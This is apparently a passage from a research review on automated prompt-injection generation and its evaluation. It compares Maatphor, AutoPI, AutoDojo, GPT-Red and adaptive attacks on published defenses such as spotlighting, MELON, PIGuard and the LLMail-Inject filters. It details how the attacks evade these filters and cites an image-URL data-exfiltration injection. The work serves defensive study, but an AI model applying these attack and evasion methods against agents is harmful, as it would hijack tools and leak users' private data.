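AutoPI's seed rewriting still differs from Maatphor's method. Its generator learns from diagnosed failures and never receives a successful example, because the search stops when it finds one. Maatphor's generator receives its earlier successes, but AutoPI's is given the user's request and the document around the injection, and it keeps to the style of the seed. Damianakis and Psounis suggest learning from successes as a future improvement. They never tested the rewriting of failed injections without the judge,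 so their results don't show how much the judge's diagnoses helped. The experiment is good evidence about repeatedly rewriting one seed, but it doesn't test Maatphor's kind of feedback.

### Two different percentages

AutoPI's 67.0% is not comparable with the 60% to 100% that Maatphor's best variants scored. AutoPI reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds within a stated limit, while each Maatphor score measures the effectiveness of a single variant.

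An ASR rises with the number of attempts, even if the attacks don't improve. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 529 attempts would break about 67% of scenarios. A variant with an effectiveness of 20% would succeed at least once in ten independent trials about 89% of the time. Maatphor would have an ASR of 100% by AutoPI's measure, because it found a working variant for each of its three tasks, but three tasks are too few for that figure to mean much.

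Maatphor attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo and mostly tried to change what it wrote, while AgentDojo's injections try to make newer agents take actions such as sending a message or moving money. A fair comparison would run both tools on the same scenarios, against the same target and with the same number of target runs, then retest the best injections from each.

### How much the instructions matter

In Maatphor's fraud task, the result depended on a few words in the goal. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* examines this kind of sensitivity on a larger scale. Michael Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and identified thirteen ways in which their instructions differed. They then took five real sets of instructions and had a language model adapt each one to three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, which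 gave 45 sets. For each set, they generated 100 jailbreak prompts, refined them with PAIR and tried them on five open models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. They could analyze the results of 20,812.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they left it undefined. Short instructions had a success rate of 18.0%, medium-length ones 14.9%, and long ones 19.2%. The level of detail made less difference, with rates of 18.3% for instructions that named a broad kind of harm, 16.1% for a subcategory, and 17.3% for a specific harm within it.

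The researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so the evidence for their effects comes from comparing five texts that also differed in other ways.

PAIR is similar to Maatphor, and the study supports the idea that changing only the attacker's instructions can change the outcome. The study doesn't explain why the best score in the fraud task rose from 20% to 100%. Those scores are for the best variants from single searches, while the study reports differences of a few percentage points averaged over thousands of attacks. Jailbreaks also have to overcome safety training, which may have mattered in the fraud task but probably had little to do with pirate speech.

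For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the study found that success fell as the instructions became more specific, so it doesn't show that a more concrete goal generally works better either. But "specific" there meant naming a particular harm, whereas Maatphor's successful goal described what the target had to print. Until someone tests that difference directly, a team using Maatphor should try several wordings of the goal before trusting a low score, and report those wordings with the results.

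## What tests of defenses and industry practice show

The Maatphor paper does not test a fix, but other researchers have since attacked many defenses with injections adapted to each one. Their results support Maatphor's premise for any defense that depends on an injection's wording. It is less clear whether a simple rewriting tool is enough to test such a defense.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

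In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues object that such evaluations usually rely on fixed lists of known attacks, or on generic attack programs run with little computing power. They instead used adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to each defense.

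The researchers used four attack methods: following a model's gradients, training an attacker with reinforcement learning, running a search in which a language model proposes changes to earlier prompts, and holding a competition with more than 500 people. For each defense, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and checked the successful attacks by hand. The search method is the most similar to Maatphor.

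| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% success against all three |
| Training the model on attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% success |
| Filters on inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% success against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
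| Hidden checks that an injection should disturb | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task with Data Sentinel, 95% success against MELON |

Defenses did much better against fixed attacks. Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. These defenses kept the success rate of AgentDojo's built-in attacks as low as 1%. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark.

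The MELON defense runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls as before. Giving the search information about this mechanism raised its success rate from 76% to 95%. A team testing its own fix knows how the fix works, but Maatphor's generator receives no description of the guardrail it must get past.

These tests favored the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had a lot of computing power, and when they attacked filters, they gave the search each filter's confidence score. They wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all, so their percentages don't show how well it would resist a tool that uses little computing power. The successful attacks also didn't have to be rewordings of the ones that had failed.

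AutoDojo better shows what a modest search can do, because it ran for only six rounds and its only feedback was how often each injection worked. It succeeded 28.0% of the time against PIGuard on a GPT-4o-mini agent, compared with zero for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues also raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's. AutoDojo also started from other published attacks, so not all of the increase came from rewording AgentDojo's.

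In a few comparisons, mostly involving weak defenses, AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack. The researchers attribute this to their requirement that AutoDojo's final injection differ from every seed. Teams should therefore test the original attack alongside its variants. They should also test the system without the defense. The fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time against an unprotected Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, so even a useless defense would have appeared to stop nearly every attack.

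An attack's success also depends on the user's request. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified the whole task, and in 54.2% when the request left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. An injection can pass for ordinary data in that content. Maatphor scores a variant with one request, so a fix that passes its test may still fail on more open-ended requests.

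He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, they took the most successful attack against each defense and averaged the success rates, which came to 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap.

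### Replaying injections against stricter designs

Some defenses limit what the agent may do, regardless of what it reads. Progent restricts the agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. DRIFT also derives rules from the request and uses a language model to look for conflicting instructions. ROPE tracks where information came from and allows a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it can trace that value to the user.

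Damianakis and Psounis tested all three defenses on 351 AgentDojo scenarios in which AutoPI had already broken an unprotected Qwen3.6-35B agent. With each defense added, they replayed one successful injection per scenario without changing it. The injections succeeded again in 7.7% of scenarios with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. The defenses also reduced the agent's success on legitimate tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent was less able to do anything.

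The three percentages are lower bounds on what an adaptive attacker could achieve in these scenarios. AutoPI had developed the injections against an agent with no added defense, and each got a single try. A real attacker could see an injection fail and revise it. In the AutoDojo experiments against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack succeeded 2.6% of the time and AutoDojo's adaptive attack 6.4%. A security team that only replays a reported attack after a fix can likewise underestimate what an attacker could achieve by revising it.

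Rewording attacks is the wrong test for a defense designed to block injected instructions regardless of their wording. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a named supplier, and a web page contains an instruction to pay someone else. A system that tracks the origin of data can refuse because the new account number came from the page. Changing the page's tone or its stated reason for the payment doesn't change where the number came from, so a thousand failed variants would provide almost no more evidence than one.

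Ma and colleagues put ROPE and another design, CaMeL, in this category, but only "whenever their policies are correctly specified". A tester should therefore look for policies that permit too much. Such policies could explain how some injections got past ROPE in the replay. Strict policies also hurt performance on legitimate tasks. CaMeL, the most effective defense overall in the AutoDojo experiments, reduced it more than any other defense on four of the five models.

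Variant testing remains useful against attacks that only change what an agent writes. Maatphor's pirate-speech injection did not need the agent to make a payment, send a message or take any other forbidden action, so limits on tool calls would probably not have stopped it.

### Generated attacks as training data

Developers can also train a model on generated attacks so that it learns to resist them. The largest published example is GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI uses internally. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and its opponents improve together. This took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training in its recent production models.

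In each round, the training program picks a user's task, a goal for the attacker, GPT-Red, and a place where GPT-Red may write, such as one email or one search result. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defending model and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real attacker couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if the injection works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red must find new ones. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained GPT-Red against many different models.

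OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human participants in 13%, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people at red teaming in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. Some of its advantage also seems to come from practice against the target. GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI built GPT-Red from, roughly matched the human participants when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better once it could query the target.

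In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human participants together broke every case in a selected set of scenarios and defenses, while an automated search broke 69%. A case counted as broken by the participants if any one of them succeeded. The search was a different attacker from GPT-Red and probably a much weaker one.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a set of these attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with several datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89% in one. GPT-Red's attacks on it in the competition scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time.

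OpenAI reported these results for its own model. They don't isolate GPT-Red's contribution, because the earlier models used for comparison differ from GPT-5.6 in many ways. A smaller, controlled experiment offers better evidence that self-play helps. In that experiment, defenders trained against an improving attacker became more robust than defenders trained against a fixed one. The paper dates the use of GPT-Red's predecessors in training to GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's announcement dates it to GPT-5.3.

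Resistance to GPT-Red doesn't guarantee resistance to other attackers. The *Climbing the Hill* attacker reached its 45.0% success rate against GPT-5.6 Terra, a member of the same model family. The two results don't contradict each other, because the training and benchmarks were different, but a low success rate for one attacker on one set of tasks may not hold for other attackers or tasks.

Training on a narrow set of attacks may even make a model more vulnerable to others. In a pilot experiment cited by Damianakis and Psounis, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks plus others generated by RL-Hammer, a reinforcement-learning attacker. After training, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The generated attacks clustered around two templates, and the researchers conclude that the model learned to recognize those patterns but not the general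 rule that outside content must not override the user's task.

In the same experiment, average success across all the fixed attacks left out of training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success of an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. The model's performance on legitimate tasks also dropped considerably, from 61.9% to 49.5%. One family of attacks appeared to become more effective, by five points. Even if that family's score rests on all 420 test cases, a difference that large between two independent samples of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The result is a reason to test unfamiliar attacks after training, but it is weak evidence that narrow training generally makes models more vulnerable to them.

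He and his colleagues tried to prevent the clustering by rewarding their attacker for strategies that its earlier attacks didn't explain. They divided each run into phases, trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested it on an unfamiliar attack. That attack's success rate rose from 20% to 25% over the run without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% over the run with it. The defenders in the rewarded run started from a much worse position, however, and finished only five percentage points ahead.

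The complete RETA defense combines varied attacks with training the model to check each action against the user's request. It held the average success rate of six adaptive attacks to 2.92% on one small model and 3.75% on another. A team that trained a filter on Maatphor's rather uniform output would need to add similar variety.

### Microsoft's tests and practice

Two of Maatphor's three authors, Salem and Paverd, later helped organize a public test of defenses. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used a simulated email assistant that could read and send messages. Participants wrote emails intended to make it send an unauthorized message. They knew which defenses were in place and learned how far each attempt had got, but couldn't read the assistant's replies. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts.

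Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded, which required reaching the model, escaping detection and producing exactly the right tool call. Persistent attackers could still beat the defenses. On the level where attacks also had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, 60.0% of the teams that tried eventually beat the text classifier, a version of Microsoft's Prompt Shields. On the same level, 31.8% of teams beat a language model acting as a judge, and 16.6% beat all the defenses together.

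For the second phase, the organizers added a blocklist that applied Maatphor's premise directly. It covered attacks from the first phase and computer-generated paraphrases of them. The organizers used the paraphrases to decide how similar a new sentence had to be before the system blocked it. No team beat the full set of defenses on GPT-4o-mini in that phase. But the organizers had also updated the classifier, the judge and several other parts, so Abdelnabi and colleagues can't say how much the blocklist contributed.

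The classifier's results are more informative because the researchers ran the old and new versions on attacks from both phases. Among attacks that had triggered the tool, the old version caught 60.4% from the first phase and 42.5% from the second. The updated version caught 67.8% and 48.7%. The update raised detection rates by six or seven percentage points, but both versions' rates were 18 or 19 points lower on the second phase's attacks. Testing the update only on the earlier attacks would have considerably overestimated how well it detected the later ones.

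The collected attacks also helped a language model write new ones. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 prompts from a list of successful techniques, without feedback from the target models. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

Microsoft's red team automates some of its work with PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that the company released in 2024. It includes sets of prompts, programs that transform them, automatic scorers and search methods such as PAIR and TAP. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel and colleagues say that automation helps cover more risks but that human judgment is essential. They also recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used for its Phi-3 models. The paper describes the company's experience, not controlled tests. PyRIT's functions overlap with Maatphor's, but that doesn't show that Microsoft built Maatphor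 into PyRIT.

Microsoft's security response center says that when someone reports a problem, it protects against "the general class of issues, including variants". Its post doesn't mention Maatphor or explain how engineers find those variants. Its example is an injection, reported by the researcher Johann Rehberger, that made an assistant display an image from an attacker's server, with the user's private data hidden in the image's address. Microsoft blocked that way of sending data out, then took similar steps against other routes, such as certain untrusted links. The variants in this example are different ways of causing the same harm. Once Microsoft has closed a route completely, an attacker can't reopen it by rewording the injection.
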